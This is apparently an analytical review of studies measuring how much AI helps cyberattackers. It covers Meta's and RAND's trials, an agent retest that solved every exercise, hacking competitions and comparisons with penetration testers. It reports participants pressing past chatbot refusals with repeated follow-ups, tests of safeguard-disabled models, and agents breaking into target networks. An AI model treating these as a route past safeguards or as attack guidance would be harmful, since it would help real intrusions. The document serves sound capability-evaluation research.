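| Participants got no guidance on how much to use the model | Lower | Practised users would probably have got more out of it |
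| The model was unmoderated | Higher than with a moderated version | It was less likely to refuse requests |
| An outage delayed the second stage for seven experts until a later day | Probably higher for experts | They were rested and had time to think about the first challenge |
| Participants timed themselves | Small, in either direction | The transcript review corrected false claims of success, but any remaining timing errors add noise |

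Hack The Box users had rated both target machines mostly in the three easiest of ten difficulty categories. This risks a ceiling effect for experts, who may do so well without AI that it has little room to help. That would push the measured uplift towards zero. Easy machines may also favour the search engine, because they tend to have well-documented weaknesses that a person can look up.

No novice finished either machine, so the machines were not too easy for them. Harder machines would probably have produced a floor effect. Scoring four phases instead of only the final result helped avoid one, because a count of novices who gained full control would have been zero in both hours.

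The participants' background could affect the result in either direction. Someone who has never used a terminal might gain more from a chatbot that explains each step, or might gain nothing because they could not carry out its advice. The results from Meta's volunteers can't show which is more likely.

### What "no uplift over search" means for people with a toolkit

Taken literally, "no uplift over search" means that people with a browser and a model did no better than people with only a browser. That would be weak evidence about people with hacking tools, because how much AI helps can depend on the tools a person already has.

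But Meta's participants had the tools in both hours. In the earlier notation, the study compares p(novice, tools, AI) with p(novice, tools, no AI), the comparison a tool-equipped control is meant to make. A missing toolkit therefore can't explain why the model seemed to add so little. The 31 technical novices already had a search engine and a prepared hacking machine, and they did not do detectably better on easy targets when they also had Llama 3 405B. Given the wide confidence interval and the fixed order of the two hours, this is weak evidence that the model added little to a toolkit.

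The study also doesn't show how much the toolkit helped, because nobody worked without one. A chatbot might help people find and install the tools, which Meta's participants didn't have to do, so the uplift for someone starting with only a browser could have been larger than the study's figure, even with the same model.

A newer study that compares novices who have a model and a toolkit with novices who have only a browser isn't directly comparable with Meta's, because Meta's control condition included the toolkit.

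## What did RAND's randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute find?

Everyone in Meta's study worked without the model first, so the study could not separate the model's effect from that of an extra hour's practice. RAND avoided this problem by using separate groups with and without AI. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level, and published the results in May 2026. They found little evidence that chatbots helped people complete a whole attack. In June 2026 RAND published a retest in which an AI agent solved every exercise from the trial in under an hour.

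### Three attack chains and 157 people

The 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, worked on exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The exercises included three end-to-end attack chains. The AI tools, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues, who carried out the retest.

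The trial had about two and a half times as many participants as Meta's study, but it provides little data on any one model. If the researchers divided the AI users evenly among the five named models, each model had about 16 users, too few to tell a strong model from a weak one. The published uplift is best read as an average over the leading chatbots of 2025.

RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and reports results for novices and for "technical" participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. The trial's summary page does not give the criteria for the tiers or the number of people in each. Researchers use the label "novice" for quite different people, so it does not make the criteria clear. Meta's novices could all use a Linux terminal. AISI, the UK institute that commissioned RAND's trial, has a "technical non-expert" level in its own tests for people with technical experience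 but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts. RAND might have put such people in either tier. If the researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their skill, they probably also put some people in the wrong tier, which would make the two tiers' results look more alike than they should.

### What did the control groups have?

RAND's summary page does not describe the control groups' tools or state whether these groups could search the web, whether the researchers blocked AI-written summaries in search results, or whether anyone received hints or training. These details would have to come from the full report, and they could considerably change what the results mean.

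| What the control groups may have had | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| The same hacking machine as the AI users | The figure shows what AI adds to a toolkit |
| A browser only, while AI users had a hacking machine | Higher, because the figure includes the toolkit's effect |
| Search results with AI-written summaries | Lower, because the controls got some help from AI |
| Training or hints | Probably lower, because these teach some of what a chatbot would explain |

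Aguirre and colleagues mention no difference between the groups except AI access, so both groups probably had the same machine. If that machine came with hacking tools, the control group had those tools too, as it effectively did in Meta's study.

The control groups also seem to have had some guidance. Aguirre and colleagues refer to the "first questions in the attack chains", which suggests that participants worked through each chain as a series of questions. Such questions can help a lot, because someone who reads "Which service is running on this machine?" knows what to look for next, even without knowing how to find it. AI users presumably saw the same questions, so this doesn't favour either arm, but a real attacker without AI wouldn't have them.

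### An 18-point gain on the easiest chain

On the easiest of the three chains, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, and this floor effect makes those results weak evidence about uplift. Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift estimates for completion across the chains and tiers as "generally" statistically insignificant.

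The summary page gives neither the completion rates behind the 18-point gain nor a confidence interval for it. The table shows how much this matters, using three invented completion rates for the control group. It assumes that half of the participants were novices, which would put about 40 in each arm.

| Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval for the 18-point gain |
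|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 | 3 to 33 points |
| 30% | 48% | 1.6 | −3 to 39 points |
| 60% | 78% | 1.3 | −2 to 38 points |

In the top row, AI more than quadruples the number of novices who finish, and the gain is statistically significant. In the other rows, AI adds about the same number of finishers, but the gain is not quite significant and is much smaller relative to the number who finish without AI. Since "generally" allows for exceptions, a reader of the summary can't tell which row is closest to the truth. The control group's completion rate would also help show what support its members had. If 60% of novices finished the chain without AI, they must have had decent tools or guidance.

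Even a significant result would call for some caution, because three chains and two tiers make six comparisons of completion rates. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one looked significant.

The difference between the tiers is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues think the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most. But again assuming 40 people per group, a 95% interval for the 13-point gap between the tiers would run from roughly 17 points in favour of the technical participants to 43 in favour of the novices. RAND labels this finding "limited evidence", which seems right.

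Technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 90% of them finished the easiest chain without AI, a gain of 5 percentage points would have halved their failure rate. Skill-levelling on an easy exercise can therefore be a ceiling effect, in which case the AI may have helped technical participants just as much on the steps they found difficult.

### Getting started and carrying on

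Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve a person's performance on every step.

Onboarding uplift can be large at the beginning of a chain of questions and almost invisible at the end. To show why, the table uses an invented example in which 100 people start a chain of five questions and, without AI, 60% of those who reach each question answer it. It shows how many of the 100 get past each question.

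| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 8 |
| AI raises only the first pass rate, to 90% | 90 | 54 | 32 | 19 | 12 |
| AI raises every pass rate, to 70% | 70 | 49 | 34 | 24 | 17 |

With onboarding uplift alone (the middle row), AI gets 30 more people past the first question but only about four more to the end. A modest improvement on every question gets nine more to the end, though it makes far less difference at the start. RAND's results look more like the middle row. In that row, scoring only completed chains would miss most of AI's effect, and scoring only the first question would greatly overstate how many new attackers would succeed. RAND recommends that future studies concentrate on "bottleneck" tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In the middle row, these are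 the four questions on which AI doesn't help.

Execution uplift is hard to measure when AI changes who reaches the later questions. Suppose that, in the same example, AI also helps with the second question. The 60 people who would have reached it anyway now pass at a rate of 70% instead of 60%, so 42 of them succeed. The 30 people who reached it only because of AI are weaker, and 30% of them pass, which adds nine. That makes 51 of 90, or 57%, compared with 60% in the control group. The AI users look slightly worse at the second question even though AI made everyone better at it. Counting successes among everyone who started avoids this problem, since 51 of 100 AI users pass the second question, compared with 36 of 100 controls. It is unclear from the summary page which method the researchers used. If they looked only at people who reached each question, they may have missed some execution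 uplift.

The onboarding result also depends more than any other on what the control groups had. A tutorial on how to use the machine would give novices some of the same basic skills that the chatbots gave them. If RAND's controls had no tutorial, the chatbots may have given help that a short video could also give. If they had one and novices with AI still got further on the first questions, the chatbots added something beyond the tutorial.

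### Why "2.2 times faster" describes only those who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison excludes almost everyone who attempted the harder chains, because they did not finish.

Randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, but AI then helps some people finish who would otherwise have failed, so the finishers in the two arms differ. The AI arm's average time includes these extra finishers, while similar people in the control arm fail and are left out of its average. Meta's average time also left out people who got stuck, but it at least compared the same people with and without the model.

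Suppose each arm has 40 novices. Eight finish without AI, taking three hours each, and 15 finish with it, a gain of about 18 percentage points. Suppose also that the eight who would have finished anyway still take three hours with AI. Any change in the average finishing time then comes from the seven extra finishers. They may take six hours each, because AI has helped weak participants finish a difficult task, or one hour each, because they are able people who would have given up early without AI.

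| | Finishers | Average time of finishers | Average time if everyone else counts as eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 of 40 | 3 h | 7 h |
| With AI, slow extra finishers | 15 of 40 | 4 h 24 min | 6 h 39 min |
| With AI, quick extra finishers | 15 of 40 | 2 h 4 min | 5 h 47 min |

If AI helped seven more novices to finish but didn't change the speed of those who would have finished anyway, it would appear to make novices almost 50% slower if the extra finishers were slow, or about 1.5 times faster if they were quick. RAND suggests that AI motivated novices, which makes the second case plausible, so selection could account for part of the 2.2.

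Selection can also bias the result the other way, hiding some of AI's benefit. The average leaves out participants who ran out of time, such as a control participant who would have needed ten hours, so the control group looks faster than it was. The true gain in speed could therefore be smaller or larger than 2.2.

The last column of the table counts every non-finisher as having taken the full eight hours. With this simple fix, each average includes all 40 people, and AI reduces the average time in both cases. Researchers could also report the share of each arm that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on, which would show speed and completion together.

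Selection probably distorts the technical participants' 1.4 speed-up less, at least on the easiest chain. AI raised their completion rate there by only 5 percentage points, so the people who finished with and without AI were more alike. The novices' larger speed-up comes from the tier where AI most changed who finished.

### Half of the AI users met refusals

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests for help with hacking. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which is about a fifth of everyone with AI access, or roughly 16 people.

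The refusals mean that RAND measured the uplift from commercial chatbots with their safeguards on, so its estimates are not an upper limit on how much the same models could have helped. Meta had given its participants an unmoderated model, which is closer to what someone could use if a model's safeguards had been removed. RAND's condition is closer to what an ordinary user of these products would face.

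A fair estimate of how much refusals held AI users back would need a third group, assigned at random to use the same models without safeguards. Comparing the users who met refusals with those who did not could be misleading, because people who got further into an attack probably asked for more dangerous things and so met more refusals. They might even have done better than the others, which would make refusals look helpful.

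### The retest: an agent solves everything

For the retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, including those that nearly all of the human participants had failed. Using the models cost less than 20 US dollars in total.

An agent does the work that a novice using a chatbot has to do between one piece of advice and the next. The chatbot user has to describe the situation, read the answer, type the command correctly on the right machine, and decide whether the output means it worked. If the command failed, the novice copies the error message back into the chat and tries again. A mistake at any of these points can end the attempt, and each round takes minutes. An agent runs the command, reads the output and tries something else, often within seconds, and it does not get discouraged. The novice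 only has to install the agent, state the goal and restart it if it gets stuck.

This would explain why novices in the trial got help with the first questions but still failed the chains. The chatbot could explain how to begin, but the novice still had to carry out every step.

Sperisen and colleagues changed more than the mode of use, however. The table lists the combinations that would be needed to separate the causes.

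| Who does the exercises | AI models | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | None | Nearly all failed the harder chains |
| Participants with a chatbot | 2025 | Nearly all failed the harder chains |
| Participants with a chatbot | 2026 | No result reported |
| Researchers running an agent | 2025 | No result reported |
| Researchers running an agent | 2026 | Solved every challenge |
| Novices running an agent | 2026 | No result reported |

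Without the missing rows, nobody can say how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act on their own. Outside evidence gives only a rough idea. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and compared them with ten professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long it takes an expert, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. RAND describes the trial's chatbots as frontier models of August 2025 and dates the agents' abilities to April 2026. On the Lyptus trend, the tasks that models complete half the time would become about 2.6 times as long over those eight months.

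That might be enough to explain the whole change, if the 2025 models fell just short of one difficult step in each chain. But the Lyptus results suggest that how much work a model is allowed to do also matters a great deal. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A person who carries messages between a chat window and a terminal probably uses far fewer tokens in a working day than an agent could, so participants in the trial may not have used a chatbot's full ability.

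In the Lyptus study, Opus 4.6 completed only half of the tasks that take experts about three hours. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both solved all of RAND's exercises, so the harder chains may be fairly quick for an expert, even if novices can't complete them.

### How far the retest can be trusted

The retest uses the human results from the earlier trial as a historical control, so conditions may have differed between the people and the agent. This matters little for the harder chains, which almost nobody completed, with or without a chatbot. No plausible difference in software or instructions would turn near-universal failure into near-universal success, and comparing the agent with either group of people gives much the same result. The details of the control condition matter more on the easiest chain, where more people succeeded.

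The times and costs are less reliable than the successes. Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. Its recorded time and cost may therefore cover only the rest of the work. Resetting every target between runs would have prevented this. Sperisen and colleagues treat the incident as a warning about real networks, where one agent could exploit a system that another had already partly broken into, and investigators might then struggle to work out who did what.

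The summary page also doesn't give the number of attempts the agent made on each challenge, whereas AISI reports average success over five or ten runs when it tests models on its own capture the flag challenges. An agent that succeeds once in five low-cost attempts is still dangerous, because an attacker can run it again. But anyone comparing it with a person who had one attempt would need to know that it doesn't succeed every time.

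The conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges depends on novices managing the agent as well as the researchers did. Sperisen and colleagues concede that installation may still daunt some non-technical people, though chatbots can help with it. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of novices installed and started the agent, 80% of those gave it a workable instruction, and 80% of those noticed and dealt with a stalled process. Then about 45% would succeed, even with an agent that never failed. On the harder chains, where nearly all humans failed, that would still be a very large uplift. It would support the claim that these attacks have become much more accessible, but not the claim that anyone who can install the agent will succeed.

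Access to the particular product may not be much of a barrier either. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. This suggests that a company's refusals and account rules would protect against this kind of use for months rather than years, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would solve RAND's exercises, which are attack chains rather than narrow tasks.

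### Does an agent's success count as uplift?

The retest compared an agent with people, so it did not measure uplift to a person. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and repairing software, defines "help" as autonomous task performance, not an improvement in human performance. RAND's subtitle for the retest likewise describes a comparison of AI agents with humans.

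But the two quantities get closer as agents improve. If an agent solves every challenge and a novice can run it, novices with AI succeed 100% of the time, and the uplift is 100% minus the control group's success rate. That would be 95 points if the controls solve 5% of the challenges and 40 points if they solve 60%. Novices would also appear to gain more than technical participants, but only because they start lower and both groups finish at 100%. Repeating RAND's exercises with agents would mostly measure the control group's performance.

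Harder exercises would delay this. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop relying on undefended vulnerable systems and include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which attack-only tests don't measure. Tests with defenders would cost much more to build, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so experimenters would have to choose a second comparator for the defenders.

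AISI has since made its targets harder but has not added human defenders. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network, starting from a Kali Linux machine. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its machines but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI noted that a human steering the agent could improve the results, but did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

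There is therefore still little evidence for the row missing from the table, novices running an agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* comes close to providing it, but it compared only one person, who had never used the agent framework before, with 29 earlier competitors in a national challenge. The study lasted almost a year and the participant kept notes on what they were learning, so by the end they were hardly a novice in RAND's sense. One person's result also can't show how many others would have given up.

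## Can teams in hacking competitions stand in for a control arm?

The study that compared one AI-equipped novice with 29 earlier competitors took its human comparison from a hacking competition. RAND's trial had 157 people, while a large online competition can attract thousands of teams, all attacking the same challenges before the same deadline. Many competitors are highly skilled, and they bring their own machines, scripts and habits, so an AI team competes against people with a full toolkit. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) notes another advantage of competitions, which is that organisers write new challenges for each event, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data.

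In a trial, the experimenter decides who gets AI, but in a competition each team decides for itself whether to use AI, how many people to bring and how many hours to spend. The scoreboard doesn't show whether a team with two solves worked for three days or lost interest after an hour.

Organisers also struggle to keep AI out of a "human-only" field. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even a ChatGPT browser window, but organisers of an online contest can't see every contestant's screen. Hack The Box lets organisers switch off the channel through which AI models read challenges and submit answers. That doesn't stop a player from pasting a challenge into a chatbot, and the company acknowledges in *MCP Server options for admins* that some players already use AI models.

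### How NeuroGrid's 3.2 becomes 0.89

In November 2025 Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with separate AI and human-only versions of the same 36 challenges. Of the 156 AI teams and 1,337 human-only teams that registered, 120 and 958 respectively attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares these active teams. The company wrote it for security executives and recommends investing in the kind of training it sells.

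| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.69 times |
| Best team of each group | 0.89 times (32 solves against 36) |

AI appears to give a threefold advantage over the whole human field but a small disadvantage against the single best team. Some of that difference is probably a ceiling effect.

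Both the AI teams and the human teams get stronger with each row of the table. Changing only the human teams would mean comparing the average AI team with the top 5% of human teams, and that ratio would be lower than 1.69, probably below 1.

Hack The Box treats the rows as career stages, with the whole field representing early-career staff and the top 5% representing the elite. But rank reflects effort as well as skill, so an expert who solved two challenges and then stopped would rank among the beginners. If Hack The Box took percentiles of active teams, the top 5% also includes only about six AI teams, compared with about 48 human teams.

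The last row also depends on the number of entrants. If every team, human or AI, had the same 1-in-500 chance of solving all 36 challenges, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 85% among 958 teams and 21% among 120. The human-only field could easily have produced the best team even if the typical AI team were just as good.

### One scoreboard, several averages

Among active teams, 87 AI teams (about 73% of them) and 441 human-only teams (about 46%) solved at least one challenge. For the teams that did, Hack The Box gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) attributes the same percentages to "top" teams, so readers can easily mistake which group they describe.

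If the 27% and 16% are average shares of the 36 challenges, the AI teams that solved something solved about ten each and the human teams about six. Including the active teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to roughly 20% and 7% and raises the ratio of the AI average to the human average to 2.7. Hack The Box got its 3.2 by a third method, dividing the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each challenge and averaging the 36 ratios.

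Hack The Box averages ratios so that popular challenges don't dominate the result, but this gives a lot of weight to challenges that few humans solved. In an invented example with two challenges, humans solve the first 40% of the time and AI teams 60%, a ratio of 1.5. Humans solve the second 2% of the time and AI teams 10%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.25, although the AI teams' average solve rate, 35%, is only 1.7 times the humans' 21%.

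The measured AI advantage also depends on the choice of challenges. Hack The Box found an advantage of 1.68 times in forensics (investigating digital evidence) and 5.15 times in secure coding, so an event with only one of these categories would have produced a very different overall figure.

All three averages are valid, but they treat teams that solved nothing differently. More than half of the active human teams solved nothing, and some of them probably opened one challenge and left. Entering an agent took more commitment. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes adapting an existing agent to the competition's interface and then spreading the 36 challenges over six machines. A team that has done this will attempt every challenge, while a human team whose members have jobs may attempt three. The measured advantage therefore includes a difference in effort.

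0ca finished fifth among the AI teams without solving any challenge by hand. Apart from a more interactive period in a code editor, which proved expensive, 0ca just started the agents, noticed when they stopped and prompted them to try something else. Hack The Box calls the AI entrants "AI-augmented teams", but at least in this case the comparison is closer to an agent against people than to people with help against people without it. The comparison also depended on money. 0ca began with a free model and tried OpenAI's Codex only on the last day, when Codex solved two hard challenges and two medium ones.

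The speed results are also unclear. Hack The Box compared median solve times and found AI teams 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast among the top 5%. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average. Both could be true, since a few very long solves raise a mean much more than a median. The times leave out teams that never solved the challenge, a problem that also affects RAND's "2.2 times faster".

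### When the strongest teams bring the agents

Hack The Box's 2026 event for company teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, shows how far self-selection can go. It ran from 15 to 20 May, with teams of 1 to 30 players. The rules allowed AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as summarising logs and writing commands, but put autonomous and semi-autonomous solving out of scope. The company reserved the right to look for suspicious timing and to interview shortlisted teams before awarding prizes.

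Some teams nevertheless registered accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts on 54 teams, of which 46 were active. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%). Only 21 teams outside the top 100 had one. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought AI help were those who needed it least.

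If strong teams are more likely to use agents, teams with agents would solve many more challenges than teams without them, even if the agents were useless. Suppose that 100 strong teams solve 30 challenges each and 900 weak teams solve 5 each, with or without an agent. If 40 strong teams and 20 weak ones use agents, the teams with agents average 21.7 solves, 3.3 times the average of 6.6 for the other teams.

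Hack The Box accepts that the association between agent accounts and stronger results doesn't prove that the agents caused those results. The agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the correct answers, so they were somewhat more productive than average. But they belonged mostly to strong teams, whose human members were probably more productive than average too. Submission counts also can't be used to tell who did the work, because a person can submit an answer that an agent found. The rules let everyone use AI as a co-pilot, so teams without an agent account were not an AI-free group.

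Comparing the event with earlier years raises different problems. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator" of the shift, but warns that the challenges, the competitors and their preparation all changed. The figures are weak evidence for AI's role. About four-fifths of the drop came between 2024 and 2025, when the number of teams that solved every challenge rose only from two to three. That number then jumped to 15 in 2026, so the changes probably had more than one cause.

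An organiser could reduce the selection problem by comparing teams of similar prior skill. Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle*, a competition that asks where AI agents provide "genuine capability uplift", requires entrants to complete a survey beforehand to be eligible for prizes. Such a survey would help distinguish teams that were already strong from those that did well because of AI, although it can't capture everything that leads a team to use an agent.

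### A rank depends on who else entered

Anthropic's competition results from 2025 show the same company's models doing very well or solving nothing, depending on the field.

| Competition | Opponents | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 10,460 teams, in an event aimed at high-school students | 297th, 32 of 41 challenges |
| AI vs Human CTF | 161 teams, eight of them AI | 30th, 19 of 20 challenges |
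| Airbnb's competition | About 180 invited teams from technology companies | 39th, 15 of 30 challenges |
| PlaidCTF | Entrants to a much harder event | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Some of the world's best teams | No challenges solved |

Claude's place in the top 3% at PicoCTF counts every team that entered. Only 6,533 teams solved anything, and Claude was in the top 5% of those. Which teams are counted matters more at the AI vs Human event. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that the best AI team came 20th of 403 teams, which is the top 5%, but that only about 150 human teams actively took part. Against those, 20th place is nearer the top 13%. The event was also fairly easy, with its difficulty listed as "Very Easy to Medium" in CTFtime's *AI vs Human CTF Challenge*.

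Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams, so its result was typical of the field. Because of this floor effect, the scores can't distinguish Claude from most of the teams.

The time at which an analyst reads the scoreboard can affect the comparison as much as which teams are on it. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth, among the best human teams. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th, well behind them.

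Human teams and an AI in the same competition may not face identical tasks. Anthropic also entered Claude in two events where teams defended a network against live attackers, and it came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9. In the first, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams. In the second, the human teams had to protect physical devices such as security cameras, but Claude did not.

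Tools also mattered at PicoCTF, where Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window and discussed them with it, and went much faster once it had Kali Linux. Anthropic didn't randomise the order of these approaches, so some of the difference could come from which challenges were left at each stage. Giving Claude a standard hacking toolkit still made the comparison fairer, because its opponents had one too.

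### The fastest human solve as a yardstick

Benchmark builders also use competitions to measure difficulty. Cybench, a set of challenges from past competitions, rates each one by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This allows a quick comparison between agents and people, since an agent that solves a challenge with a first solve time of one hour has solved something that took the fastest human team an hour.

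The first solve time, however, comes from only one team. No other team may have solved a challenge that the fastest team solved in ten minutes. First solve time is therefore a poor guide to novices' chance of success without AI, which is what an uplift study needs.

The fastest time also gets shorter as more teams enter. Suppose solve times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, with an average of ten hours. The fastest of ten such teams would take about an hour on average, and the fastest of 100 would take about six minutes. Judged by the fastest time, the same challenge would look ten times easier in the second competition.

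If solve times are counted from a challenge's release, they include the time before anyone tries it, so a challenge that every team leaves until the second day will look very hard. At the AI vs Human event, a researcher launched Claude 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculates that it would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. Human teams also lose time to late starts and sleep.

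In recent competitions, the fastest solve credited to a human team may have come from AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams at recent qualifying events were the first to solve intermediate cryptography challenges, in times that no person could plausibly match. The researchers also asked the organisers of a beginners' competition about their AI policy, and the organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models were not much help. The researchers then ran an agent, which solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes.

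Organisers can't easily remove AI-assisted solve times from the record. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie describes designing challenges that a language model would solve much faster than a good human player. Many teams finished one of them in about ten minutes, but no team lost its place for speed alone, because speed is imperfect evidence of AI use. First solve times from before capable agents existed are therefore a safer measure of human performance than times from 2026, though a fixed set of older challenges will become too easy as models improve. According to 0ca, Claude models went from solving 20% of Cybench to 86% in about ten months.

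### Academic studies with little or no AI-free comparison

Academic researchers have seen more of what competitors did, since they can record conversations and survey participants, but they have still had trouble finding people who worked without AI.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* covers a 24-hour university event in which 41 of the 95 competitors joined the study. The researchers gave all 41 an AI assistant, so the study can't show how much the assistant helped. Alongside the event, they ran four agent frameworks with three Claude models each on the same challenges, allowing each agent up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than 100 US dollars. The human teams included people with the AI assistant, so the study compared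 agents working alone with people who could also use AI.

The researchers also compared competitors by experience. Among those who reported little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate to high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. The difference is weak evidence that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking, because the researchers measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges that people had solved with AI. Anyone who scored highly on that measure had also practised hacking.

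The competitors' conversation logs are more informative, because they show why a chatbot's help may not raise a team's score. Before the event, most participants said they preferred to understand commands before running them, but the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant pasting back the result was 23 seconds. Competitors often did little more than pass commands and results between the chatbot and the computer, and their weak instructions limited the model's performance.

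Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, studied a competition in which every team had to use language models. They compared teams that steered a model by hand, teams that built autonomous agents, and teams that did both. The agent-based and mixed approaches did better on challenges that needed repeated testing and tool use. But teams chose their own approach, and the organisers offered up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised systems, so the more capable builders may have chosen agents. To earn points, teams had to submit conversation logs or agent records. Such records are good evidence of how a team used AI, but they cannot establish that a team did not use it.

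Of the three comparison groups, only the one in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* might include people working without AI. The novice, one of the two researchers, used an agent framework to attempt five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition. The comparison group was 29 earlier competitors who reported their results in a survey, though only some of them answered for each challenge.

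| Challenge (stated difficulty) | Novice with AI | Respondents' average time | Respondents who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 7 h | 1.8 h | 89% of 18 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 1 h | 0.8 h | 100% of 7 |
| Nokia (easy) | 1 h | 2.3 h | 100% of 10 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | Unsolved after 10 h | 3.3 h | 25% of 4 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 h | 7.7 h | 50% of 4 |

The novice solved four of the five, including the hardest, but the times were mixed. CorpoFeed took the novice almost four times as long as the respondents' average because the framework could not use a debugging program correctly and the novice had to do some of the work by hand.

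Several features of the comparison probably make AI look less useful than it was. The researchers recruited respondents through the competition's Discord server, where people who had done well may have been more likely to reply. The respondents also reported their own times for challenges from the year before. Only 31% said they had no experience of integrating AI into their work, so the "unaided" group may have included many people who had used it on these challenges.

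Other features have the opposite effect. The novice had about six years of experience operating computer systems and had practised with the framework on another set of challenges first. The researchers ran no significance test, reasoning that one person is neither a sample nor an average. A second novice with the same background, attempting the same five challenges without AI, would have been a closer comparison than any of the 29 respondents.

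## What changes when the comparison is with professional penetration testers?

Professional penetration testers are a narrower group than the entrants in an open hacking competition, who range from beginners to experts and whose skill an analyst has to guess. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and the testers bring years of practice, their own scripts and established methods. An experimenter who compares AI with them usually wants to know whether AI can replace skilled labour, rather than whether it helps an unskilled user.

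Whether AI helps a novice and whether it matches a professional are separate questions that can have opposite answers. An agent that matches a professional may be useless to a novice who can't get it running, and a chatbot that doubles a novice's success may still leave the novice far behind a professional. In an uplift trial, a difference of zero means that AI did not change how well people did, but when an agent works alone against professionals, it means that the software did as well as trained staff.

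### Ten testers on a live university network

The fullest comparison is by Lin and colleagues, who had ten professionals and several AI agents test the computer science network of a large university. They recruited the professionals through referrals and security communities and paid each a flat 2,000 US dollars. All ten held at least one security certification, and four had found critical flaws in applications with 500,000 or more users.

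The testers had four days of access and agreed to spend at least ten hours on the work. They started with a student-level account and a Kali machine in the cloud. They could run their preferred scanners, and some wrote scripts, but the researchers told them to keep the default terminal and command shell so that the recordings would be comparable. Lin and colleagues assume this restriction did little harm because the default tools are widely used.

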